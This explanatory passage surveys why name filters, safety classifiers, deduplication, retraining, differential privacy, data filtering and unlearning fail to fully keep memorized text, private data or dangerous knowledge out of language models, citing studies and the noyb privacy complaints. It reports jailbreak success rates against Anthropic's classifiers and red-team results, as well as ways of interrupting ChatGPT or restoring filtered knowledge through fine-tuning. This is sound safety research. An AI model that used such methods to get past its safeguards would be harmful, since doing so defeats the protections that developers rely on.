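A name filter also affects everyone who shares the name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. One real David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had already been mistaken for a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list who had used the name as an alias. The professor's family told The New York Times that he had faced blocked travel plans and frozen payments until his death in 2023. OpenAI would not say whether his case was related to the error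 in ChatGPT.

Blocked names also gave other people a way to interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, who writes and tests prompts at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" faintly in a picture of a maths problem. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user might not have known why. Ars Technica points out that a website owner could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

### Blocking the person or correcting the error

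OpenAI gave a reason for such broad blocks in a dispute over a date of birth. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT had repeatedly got wrong. Max Schrems, the group's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. The complaint relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected.

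According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block data when a prompt contained Schrems's name, but only by blocking everything about him.

Blocking a person's name makes sense if the only tool is a list of strings, because the name is the only part of a false statement about their birthday that stays the same. An 80-year span contains about 29,000 possible birth dates, and only one is right. Each can be written in several formats, or implied by an age or a star sign. If a developer blocks one wrong date, the model can still produce another, and a filter that removed every date near the name would also remove the right one.

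noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) objects that after such a block "the false information still remains in the system". That may be too simple. If the model never learned the birthday, its weights may hold no particular wrong date, and it may just be producing a plausible one. The fault is then that the model guesses when it should admit that it doesn't know. Either way, the block leaves the cause in place.

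The group's second complaint concerns a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that two of his sons, aged seven and ten, had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that a court had convicted Holmen of murdering them and trying to murder his third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But he does have three sons, his home town is Trondheim, and the age gap in ChatGPT's answer was close to the real gap between two of the boys, according to the complaint (noyb, 2025).

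Some of these details may come from text about Holmen in the training data, and others may be coincidence, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. He could not find out which were which, because OpenAI answered his complaint with a standard letter. The true details made the story more believable and tied it to him. Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it.

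In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen, and suggested a fine. Deleting the output would not change the model, and cleaning the training data might not help, because the data may contain no false article to delete. Fine-tuning could teach the model the correct answer or train it to say that it has no information, but OpenAI would have to check that the change also worked for differently worded questions.

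By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had already stopped repeating the story. OpenAI had added web search, so ChatGPT now looked people up before answering questions about them. Search puts better information in the prompt without using a list of banned strings or changing the weights, and unlike a name filter, it lets ChatGPT give a useful answer. However, it only helps when ChatGPT searches and finds reliable pages, and noyb argues that the false data may still be in the model.

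Neither complaint has led to a decision. The case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that it could not decide the birthday case alone, and that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling it by January 2025. In October 2026, two and a half years after the filing, noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as pending. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* confirmed that month that the Irish commission had also taken the lead in Holmen's case, which noyb listed as pending in late November.

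OpenAI has a form for people who want their personal data kept out of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks them to identify the data, such as a name, email address or phone number, and to explain why it should be removed. Staff weigh each request against freedom of expression and the public interest, and may refuse it. OpenAI says it can't independently investigate disputed facts, so people have to supply evidence that a statement is false. OpenAI promises only that approved data will stop appearing in answers, and the page doesn't mention changing the model.

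### Copilot's banned words and Google's missing gorillas

An early version of GitHub Copilot contained a list of 1,170 banned words. If one appeared in the programmer's text or in Copilot's suggestion, Copilot gave no response. The list was stored as hashes, codes computed from the words, so nobody could read it directly. But anyone can hash the words in a dictionary and see which codes match. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, recovered words from the list. Besides offensive terms, it included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist", according to NYU's *Banned*.

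A programmer building a country menu for a web form needs the word "Israel", and election software may need the names of political movements. Dolan-Gavitt called the approach "really just a list of bad words" and thought that some entries were meant to spare GitHub embarrassment rather than to protect users. He and his colleagues had also found that Copilot often suggested code with security flaws. The list could not stop such code, which can do damage without containing any offensive words.

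Google had used a similar fix for image recognition. In 2015 it released Google Photos, which labels the people and objects in a user's pictures. A few months later, software engineer Jacky Alciné reported that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologized and removed the label. Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, said at the time that the company was working on longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces, according to Business2Community.

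Eight years later, Google Photos still couldn't find gorillas, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Business2Community describes a New York Times test in which the app also would not label baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys.

The app chose its labels from a fixed list, so rewording was not a problem and removing "gorilla" stopped that insult completely. Losing one animal label was a minor drawback by comparison. But the removal did not make the system better at telling people from apes, and users could no longer see whether it still confused them. Google may have improved its recognition of dark-skinned faces in those eight years, but it evidently did not trust the result enough to restore the label.

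### Why dangerous know-how needs a different filter

Word lists are even less effective at blocking instructions that could help someone build a weapon. The name of a poison appears in detective novels, safety sheets and hospital guidelines, so blocking it would mostly affect harmless users. A dangerous step in a procedure may contain only ordinary laboratory words about temperatures, quantities and equipment. The danger depends on how the words fit together, how detailed the instructions are and what the user has asked for.

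A semantic classifier is a model trained to estimate the probability that a text belongs to a forbidden category. If the estimate is above a threshold, the software blocks the text. With a lower threshold, the software blocks more dangerous text but also refuses more harmless requests. An input classifier screens the user's prompt, and an output classifier screens the answer.

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, calls its version constitutional classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*:

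1. The developer writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. A language model writes many example prompts and answers for each category.
3. Software produces variants of these examples in other languages and writing styles.
4. The developer trains the input and output classifiers on the examples, along with ordinary harmless requests so that they learn not to refuse too much.

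The third step deals with the weakness of string matching, because the classifiers are trained on the same content in many wordings and can learn what those wordings have in common. If a new danger emerges, the developer can add it to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without retraining Claude.

The output classifier updates its estimate after every token and can stop an answer partway through. Users therefore don't have to wait for a check of the finished answer, as they do with the simplest string filters.

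### Protection, false refusals and cost

The first prototype of Anthropic's classifiers was very hard to get past, but it refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. The company then tested an improved version on 10,000 artificially generated prompts designed to get around Claude's safeguards. The share of prompts that succeeded fell from 86% with no classifiers to 4.4% with the improved version.

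The improved version refused 0.38 percentage points more of Claude's ordinary traffic, or about one extra refusal in 260 conversations. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, whereas a MemFree lookup adds almost none.

Whether 4.4% is low enough depends on what the filter is for. If a copyright filter misses 4.4% of copied passages, the publisher loses a little. But one complete answer about a chemical weapon may be enough to do serious harm, and a determined user can keep trying. The 10,000 prompts were artificial, so the figure doesn't measure how often skilled people would succeed.

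*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a more accurate system that needs less computation. The system checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be dangerous as a reply to a particular question. Because the system uses this context, Glukhov and colleagues' strictest proof does not apply to it.

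Most of the savings in computation come from checking in two stages. A classifier that needs little computation screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The system also uses linear probes, very small classifiers that read the numbers Claude computes internally while it writes. Claude computes these numbers anyway, so the probes add little work. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

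The new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or one conversation in 2,000. Most of these refusals are probably still mistakes, because dangerous requests are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 contains one, at least 49 of every 50 refusals are wrong. These mistakes are tolerable when the aim is to prevent mass casualties, but they would be harder to justify for milder harms. The refusal rate also varies between users. A biologist, for example, is much more likely to be refused than someone planning a holiday.

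Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the new system. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that worked for most forbidden questions. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 4.4%, which came from an automated test.

A classifier like this would not have helped Holmen. It can recognize that an answer describes a murder, but a true report of a murder reads just like an invented one. Whether instructions are dangerous depends mostly on the instructions and the conversation around them, but a filter would need to check the story about Holmen against a reliable source to catch it. Blocking every statement that links a named person to a crime would also block accurate news about convicted murderers.

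Constitutional classifiers are still patches that the developer applies while the model is in use, though they don't work at the level of strings. Even the linear probes only read Claude's internal signals. The classifiers leave Claude's weights unchanged, so the dangerous knowledge is still in the model unless the developer has filtered it out of the training data or managed to remove it through unlearning. Anthropic can keep the classifiers running because it doesn't release Claude's weights.

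## Do deduplication and retraining keep text out of a model?

A filter has to catch a memorized text every time the model outputs it. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the model from memorizing the text. They usually do this through deduplication, which means removing repeated passages from the training data, because models mostly memorize text that occurs many times.

Web data contains a lot of repetition. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, a public collection of 360 million web pages. C4's makers had already tried to remove duplicates.

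### Finding the repeats

Comparing every page in C4 with every other page would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons. To find exact repeats, Lee and colleagues sorted the text instead, using a suffix array. The word "banana" has six suffixes, which are the strings that start at each letter and run to the end of the word. In alphabetical order, with their starting positions, they are:

a (6), ana (4), anana (2), banana (1), na (5), nana (3).

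Suffixes that begin alike are now neighbours. "Ana" and "anana" share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs twice in "banana", starting at the second and fourth letters. For a training set, the software joins all the documents into one long string, sorts the suffixes, and scans the list once for neighbours that share at least their first 50 tokens. It then deletes one copy of the shared passage.

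This misses pages that differ in a few words, such as thousands of flight advertisements with different airports. For these, Lee's team used MinHash, which compares whole documents. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The software splits each document into overlapping runs of five tokens.
2. A hash function turns each run into a number.
3. The software keeps the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their overlap, the measure applied earlier to the two Austen sentences.
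4. The software repeats this many times to build a fingerprint of each document, and looks for documents whose fingerprints partly agree.

With the settings in the paper, the chance of flagging two documents with overlap *s* is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

The software has a 99.5% chance of flagging two documents that overlap by 80%, a 30% chance if they overlap by 70% and a less than 2% chance if they overlap by 60%. It then calculates the edit distance between the documents in each flagged pair and treats them as duplicates if they are more than 80% alike.

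Changing every tenth word defeats both methods, just as it defeats a 10-gram output filter. A novel altered this way would share no run of 50 tokens with the original. Half of its five-word runs would still match, but these would make up only a third of the distinct runs in the two texts combined, so MinHash would almost never flag the copy.

### How much deduplication helps

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on a different version of C4. Each model wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows how much of this output was verbatim copies at least 50 tokens long.

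| Training data | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate pages removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated 50-token passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication has fewer drawbacks than most other safeguards. It reduced copying by about 90% after one pass, and the models predicted new text as well as before or better. Training also took less compute because there was less data.

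Models generate repeated passages disproportionately often. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, 2022) found that models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. If this pattern held for any number of copies, the rate would grow with the cube of that number, and removing half the copies would cut it by seven-eighths. Kandpal and colleagues also generated a million texts from each of two of Lee's models. The texts from the model trained on the original C4 contained 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from the training data, compared with 68,090 from the model trained without repeated passages.

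So a deduplicated model still copies training text. Carlini and colleagues suspect that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of data will miss some duplicates. Even so, deduplication is common. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's developers removed duplicates and near-duplicates to reduce memorization.

Deduplication can also remove text that should stay. Lee and colleagues point out that credits are often repeated across documents, so a model trained on deduplicated data may learn a text without its attribution. For example, strict deduplication of public code would delete the GNU General Public License notice from nearly every file but leave the code.

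### Near copies add up

A model can memorize a passage from many slightly different versions of it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, call these versions fuzzy duplicates and measured how much each contributes. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens with a language model, added some of them to the training data along with altered copies, and tested how well the trained model's probabilities revealed which passages it had trained on. They then worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect. These are the results for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo:

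| Altered copy | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced therefore increased memorization more than one exact copy. Three other models gave similar results. GPT-4o's paraphrases increased memorization more than Llama's, but they kept more of the original words, so Shilov and colleagues think that shared wording matters much more than shared meaning.

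They then looked for fuzzy duplicates in SlimPajama, a training set of 627 billion tokens from which its makers had already removed near-identical documents. They chose 100 passages that each still occurred about 1,000 times. On average, each passage had about 4,000 other versions that differed from it by at most 14 edits. Removing exact repeats of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits. If each of these has at least 0.3 times the effect of an exact copy, and the effects add up, together they have at least the effect of about 750 exact copies.

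Shilov's team chose these passages because they were so common, so they are not typical. One group is Wikipedia articles about French communes that follow the same template. But SlimPajama contains over 700,000 passages with at least 1,000 exact copies, so the problem isn't limited to a few unusual cases. A stricter rule, such as removing every repeated run of 20 tokens, would catch more of the versions but also delete more useful text.

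### How few copies are enough?

It is hard to tell whether an ordinary model memorized a sentence because the sentence was repeated or because it was simple. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) solved this by randomly choosing which texts to add to the training data and how many times, from zero to 256. They trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and published the models and data.

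Text repeated the same number of times was memorized less strongly by a model trained on 500 billion tokens than by one trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive text with more data, although five times the data also means five times the training cost. Larger models memorized text from fewer copies. For some test questions, a single copy raised the accuracy of models trained on 100 billion tokens. After training on 16 copies of an invented biography, the eight-billion-parameter model could pick out a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but did much worse when the prompt contained only the name.

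Deduplication protects facts less well than it protects wording. Wei and colleagues trained another model on differently worded versions of the biographies, and it could still supply the personal details. When there were many copies, the larger model was better at answering questions containing only a name after training on paraphrases than after training on identical copies. This is compatible with Shilov's result, because paraphrases can help a model learn the fact they share while doing little to help it recite a particular passage.

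A developer who deletes the file of a popular novel may still leave quotations from it in reviews and on fan sites, many of them too short for a 50-token rule to catch. Wei and colleagues expected popular books to be easier to memorize than obscure ones, but found no noticeable difference in the smaller model and only a slight one in the larger. However, they had first removed web pages that matched the inserted passages, so their experiment provides little evidence about the effect of quotations.

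Memorization also depended on when the inserted texts appeared in training. The finished one-billion-parameter model had not memorized them when they appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it had memorized more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. This suggests that a developer should put sensitive data early in training, although later training can bring some of it back.

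### Removing one person's data can expose another's

Deduplication can't help when a private detail occurs only once. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, using email addresses from the energy company Enron. They inserted each address once into a set of Wikipedia passages and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on those passages. They then sent the model 25,000 prompts, identified the addresses in its output, deleted them from the data, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL on what was left.

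The new model no longer gave out the deleted addresses, but it gave out others that the first model had not. Borkar and colleagues had to repeat the procedure four times before the same prompts produced no more addresses. Because training is partly random, they also trained five models on the unchanged data for comparison. The models trained after a deletion consistently revealed more new addresses than those five did. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect.

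The first model had already given the newly exposed addresses fairly high probabilities, so Borkar and colleagues think it had nearly memorized them. A company that deletes one person's data on request may therefore expose someone else's, so it would have to run the extraction tests again after each deletion.

Adding addresses to the training data also exposed some that were already there. When the number of addresses was doubled, the prompts extracted 283 instead of 57, and some of the additional ones had been in the data before. Another 177 addresses could be extracted only later in training, after the model had trained on similar ones. When the researchers removed the later text that contained matching names and trained again, only ten of the 177 were extracted. Fine-tuning on a company's customer records could therefore expose personal data from a much earlier stage of training, even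 if the developer had deliberately put that data at the beginning.

Borkar's experiments used fine-tuning data that contained unusually many email addresses. They show that these effects exist, but not how large they would be when training a commercial chatbot.

### What retraining costs

If a finished model has memorized a text, the developer can remove the text from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Borkar and colleagues call this the current gold standard for removal. It depends on finding every copy of the text, including inexact ones.

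A common rule of thumb for the cost is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about twice as many operations when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. Llama 3's training data contained 15 trillion tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters, training on that much data takes

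6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A GPU, the type of chip developers use for training, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, the job would take about 4.4 million GPU-hours, or 18 days on 10,000 GPUs. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost almost $9 million, not counting fine-tuning or safety testing.

A novel of 100,000 words makes up about one part in 110 million of such a training set, but the developer has to repeat the whole training run to remove it. Developers can handle many removal requests in one run, which lowers the cost of each but makes people wait. Unless a court or regulator orders them to delete the model, most will look for a cheaper substitute such as unlearning. Retraining also doesn't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

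Even a perfectly retrained model can output the deleted information, because it may infer it from other data, as in the earlier example of a person's health status. Wei and colleagues tested a form of this by training Hubble models on chats between people with made-up personalities, which the chats did not state outright. At best, a model given a personality picked the right username out of ten 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When given a username and asked for the personality, it did little better than guessing. These fairly small models could therefore make such inferences, but not reliably.

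A retrained model can also still copy the deleted text from its prompt, for example when a web search finds it.

### Training methods that limit memorization

Some methods limit memorization during training, so the developer doesn't have to identify the sensitive texts beforehand. *Differential privacy* does this with a mathematical guarantee. The training program limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise to each change. For any possible result of training,

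P(result with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers that the developer chooses. If both are small enough, the finished model is almost the same whether or not the example was in the data.

The guarantee of differential privacy weakens when a text is repeated. With ten copies and a negligible δ, the factor e^ε becomes e^(10ε). If ε is 1, the factor rises from 2.7 to about 22,000, which is too high to be much of a limit. Kandpal and colleagues therefore consider deduplication necessary even with differential privacy.

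*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy throughout. Many developers apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which takes less compute. The VaultGemma team warns that this creates a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorized private data and fine-tuning doesn't erase it.

The main drawback of differential privacy is that the noise makes learning harder, so a developer needs more computing power or must accept a weaker model. The noise also affects a useful fact that appears in only a few documents the same way it affects a secret. This may be one reason for the conflict named in the title of *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026).

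The *goldfish loss* is simpler but comes without such a guarantee. Normally, the training program adjusts the weights to make every token in a passage more probable. With the goldfish loss, it skips one token in every *k*, so the model never learns those tokens from that passage and has to guess them. The program chooses which tokens to skip by hashing the tokens before them, so it skips the same ones in every exact copy of the passage. If it chose at random, the model could learn from one copy what it had missed in another.

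Small differences in probability again compound over a long passage. Suppose the model gives each learned token a probability of 99.9% and each skipped token 95%, and the program skips every third token. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) calculates that skipping lowers the chance of reproducing 16 tokens from 98.41% to 75.26%. On the same assumptions, skipping lowers the chance of reproducing 500 tokens from about 61% to one in 7,000.

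*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested the goldfish method on models with up to eight billion parameters, which trained on the same book passages 128 times. The researchers gave each model 50 tokens from a passage and scored how closely its next 500 matched the original, with 1 meaning identical. The ordinary eight-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. The method skipped only 2% of the tokens in training, and the goldfish models did as well as ordinary ones on standard tests.

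The method works best when used from the start of training. *Democratizing AI* (2025) applied it to finished models during further training on Wikipedia pages, skipping every second token. Exact copying fell to about the same level as for pages the models had not trained on, but it rose slightly in the largest model, which had 405 billion parameters. That model had probably already learned the skipped tokens from Wikipedia pages in its original training data.

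Skipping every second token also means the model learns less from each page. If one word differs between two copies of a passage, the hash changes, and the program may skip different tokens after that word. A model trained on many such near copies could then learn the whole passage. Even when the method works, the model may fill in the skipped tokens with plausible alternatives and produce a near-verbatim copy.

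### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

A model can learn dangerous know-how from many documents without memorizing any of them, and neither deduplication nor retraining is meant to prevent this. To keep such knowledge out, the developer has to remove the whole subject from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the data for some of the models.

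The filter first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist terms. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set and 9% of a smaller set for the final stage. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final stage, which cut the share removed there to 5%. Word lists had worked badly on the output of ChatGPT and Copilot, but their errors are easier to tolerate here because a false alarm removes one document out of hundreds of millions and doesn't interrupt a user. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

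The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subjects when they couldn't compare the answer options. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood this better than the alternatives in almost every test, for up to 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards, added after training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid one of them, circuit breaking, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

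This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers can't rely on an output filter. But the protection is limited. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can do that much could easily do more. They expect good training material to be the main obstacle, since the harmless substitute they used cost over $200,000 to make, including its test questions. *DETER* (2026) cites later work in which filtering also withstood extensive fine-tuning, but warns that stronger fine-tuning settings can make safeguards look much less durable. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that missing information may not fully explain the resistance of the *Deep Ignorance* models.

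Filtering also depends on labelling documents accurately, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies as the main difficulty at this scale. A dangerous paragraph can appear in an otherwise useful document, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers than models trained on it.

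The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with a chatbot's help and included a scientific abstract containing the answer in each prompt. The filtered models performed well because they could still read and reason about biology, even though they lacked the facts. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made them much worse at answering these questions. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the abstract.

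This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train a model without the dangerous material and keep that material in a separate database. A vetted biologist could then let the model search the database, while other users would get a model that had never learned its contents.

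## Does unlearning remove text or only hide it?

Retraining a large model to remove one novel costs millions of dollars. Unlearning is meant to achieve much the same result by briefly training the finished model further. The developer prepares a *forget set*, such as the text of the novel, and usually a *retain set* of other text the model should still handle well. The methods differ mainly in their loss, the number that training minimizes.

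### Training in reverse

In ordinary training, the loss for a passage is

L = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ),

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Gradient ascent*, the simplest unlearning method, computes this loss on the forget set but adjusts the weights to make it larger, so every correct token becomes less probable.

Suppose a model has memorized the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* and gives "wife" a probability of 99% after "must be in want of a". At each step, the program lowers the model's score for "wife" and raises the scores of other words. The size of these changes is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the model's current probability for "wife".

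| Probability of "wife" | Loss for this word | Relative size of the push |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001% | 13.8 | almost 1 |

In ordinary training, the updates to the weights shrink as the model improves, but in gradient ascent they grow as the word becomes less likely. The loss has no upper limit, so the process never finishes by itself. The model may still produce the sentence if the developer stops too early, while stopping too late means the weights keep changing long after the model has stopped producing it.

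Those changes damage other abilities because the model uses the same weights for all its writing. The program also lowers the probability of "in", "of" and "a", which are in Austen's sentence for grammatical reasons. The loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows a model that, after gradient ascent, answered a biology question with a string of broken verbs and stray apostrophes.

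*Gradient difference* limits the damage by adding ordinary training on the retain set:

L = −L(forget set) + α × L(retain set).

A larger α protects the model's general ability better but makes it forget less.

### Two gentler methods

*Negative preference optimization*, or NPO, weakens the push as the passage becomes less likely. Its loss is

L = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where *p* is the probability that the model now gives the whole passage, *p₀* is the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a small constant. The push is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by

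2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β).

This factor starts at 1. If β is 0.1, it falls to 0.18 by the time the passage is ten billion times less probable than before. A 50-token passage reaches that point if each token loses a little over a third of its probability. NPO therefore does less damage than gradient ascent, but its updates also get smaller once the passage is unlikely to appear, whether or not the model still encodes it.

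*RMU*, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, changes the numbers that the model computes internally instead of its output probabilities. If *h* stands for these numbers at a chosen layer of the network, and *h₀* for the same numbers in the original model, the loss is

L = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖².

The first term pushes the numbers towards a random direction *u*, scaled by a constant *c*, when the model processes text on the unwanted subject, so the later layers receive something close to noise. The second term keeps the numbers unchanged for other text. Researchers mostly use RMU for whole subjects, such as dangerous biology, rather than for particular passages.

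### Obliviate: changing a few words

A copyright holder may only want a model to stop reciting a book. *Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes a method for this narrower goal. The model should still be able to discuss Harry Potter, but not reproduce pages of the novels.

The method changes tokens at regular intervals. With the standard setting, it skips five tokens, changes the next, and so on. For each token it changes, the training program does the following:

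1. It takes the ten tokens that the model considers most probable.
2. It removes the top one, which is the memorized token.
3. It rescales the other nine so that their probabilities add up to 100%.
4. It trains the model to match these new probabilities.

Suppose that after "must be in", a model gives "want" a probability of 90%, "need" 6% and eight other words 4% in total. The new target gives "want" zero, "need" 60% and the eight other words 40% in total. Training on this target changes the model's weights so that it uses its own second choice, much as MemFree makes it do during generation without changing the weights.

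The full loss has two parts:

L = λ₁ × L(forget) + λ₂ × L(maintain).

The first part measures how far the model's probabilities for the selected tokens are from the altered list, and the second measures how far its probabilities for all other tokens are from the original model's. The second part is essential, because the model stopped working when Russinovich and Salem left it out.

Researchers tested Obliviate on four models with six to eight billion parameters. In one experiment, they first trained the models to recite ten invented articles, and Obliviate then cut the longest match with the original from 270–380 words to fewer than 12. In another, they used passages from ten famous books that the models had already memorized, and the longest matches fell to between two and five words. Changing just one token in 51 still cut the longest match in the invented articles from over 380 to 68,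 because once the model produces a different word, it usually continues with different text.

Russinovich and Salem report that scores on standard tests fell by less than 1%. Their tables show two exceptions, both drops in accuracy of about two percentage points for the model Qwen on a test of common-sense reasoning. When they changed every token instead of every sixth, the model began to repeat itself.

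Obliviate deliberately leaves a book's content in the model. Its developers acknowledge that a determined user could still extract that content, for example through a long series of yes-or-no questions, and say they aim to prevent copying in normal use. They also point out that Obliviate makes it harder for authors to get a model to recite their work, which is how authors often try to prove that a company trained on it.

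### What a forgetting test measures

Most tests of unlearning produce at least two scores, one for how badly the model now does on the forget set and one for how well it still does on everything else.

*Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, was an early and well-known attempt at unlearning. They estimated what a model would write if it had never read about Harry Potter, then trained a model on those answers. The trained model seemed not to know the books, but other researchers recovered information about them from it in several ways, including by changing the format of the questions.

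In TOFU, a test from 2024, researchers fine-tune a model on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then try to remove what it learned about some of them. Because the model can't have learned about these authors anywhere else, researchers can compare the result with a model that was never trained on those facts. MUSE, from the same year, uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks separately whether the model still recites the text, can answer questions about its content, or shows signs of having been trained on it.

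Tests of unlearning mostly measure what the model outputs. *K-Bench* (2026) points out that many unlearning methods are based on the assumption that a question-and-answer test is enough to show what knowledge is left. Such a test can't show whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a stricter definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949, and that somebody had trained and then unlearned a model in that world. If unlearning really removes the date, nobody could tell the two models apart by examining their weights. In mathematical terms, the *mutual information* between the answer *Y* and the unlearned weights *U(θ)* is zero:

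I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Nobody can calculate whether unlearning has removed information from a large model, but researchers can try to recover it. If they succeed without supplying the information themselves, the model still contained it.

### Retraining on related facts

Deeb and Roger's test works like this:

1. They take a set of facts that can't be worked out from each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and split it into five groups.
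2. They make the model unlearn all five.
3. They retrain it on four of the groups.
4. They test it on the fifth.

The retraining doesn't contain the answers to the test. If the model suddenly gets them right, unlearning had only hidden them.

The *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its main training, the rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested (gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers). The rate slightly overstates the recovery because the questions were multiple-choice, and guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 70% after retraining, for example, a rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored about 62%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score.

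Deeb and Roger tried settings of the unlearning method RMU so strong that the model's accuracy on other subjects dropped to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the unlearned dates.

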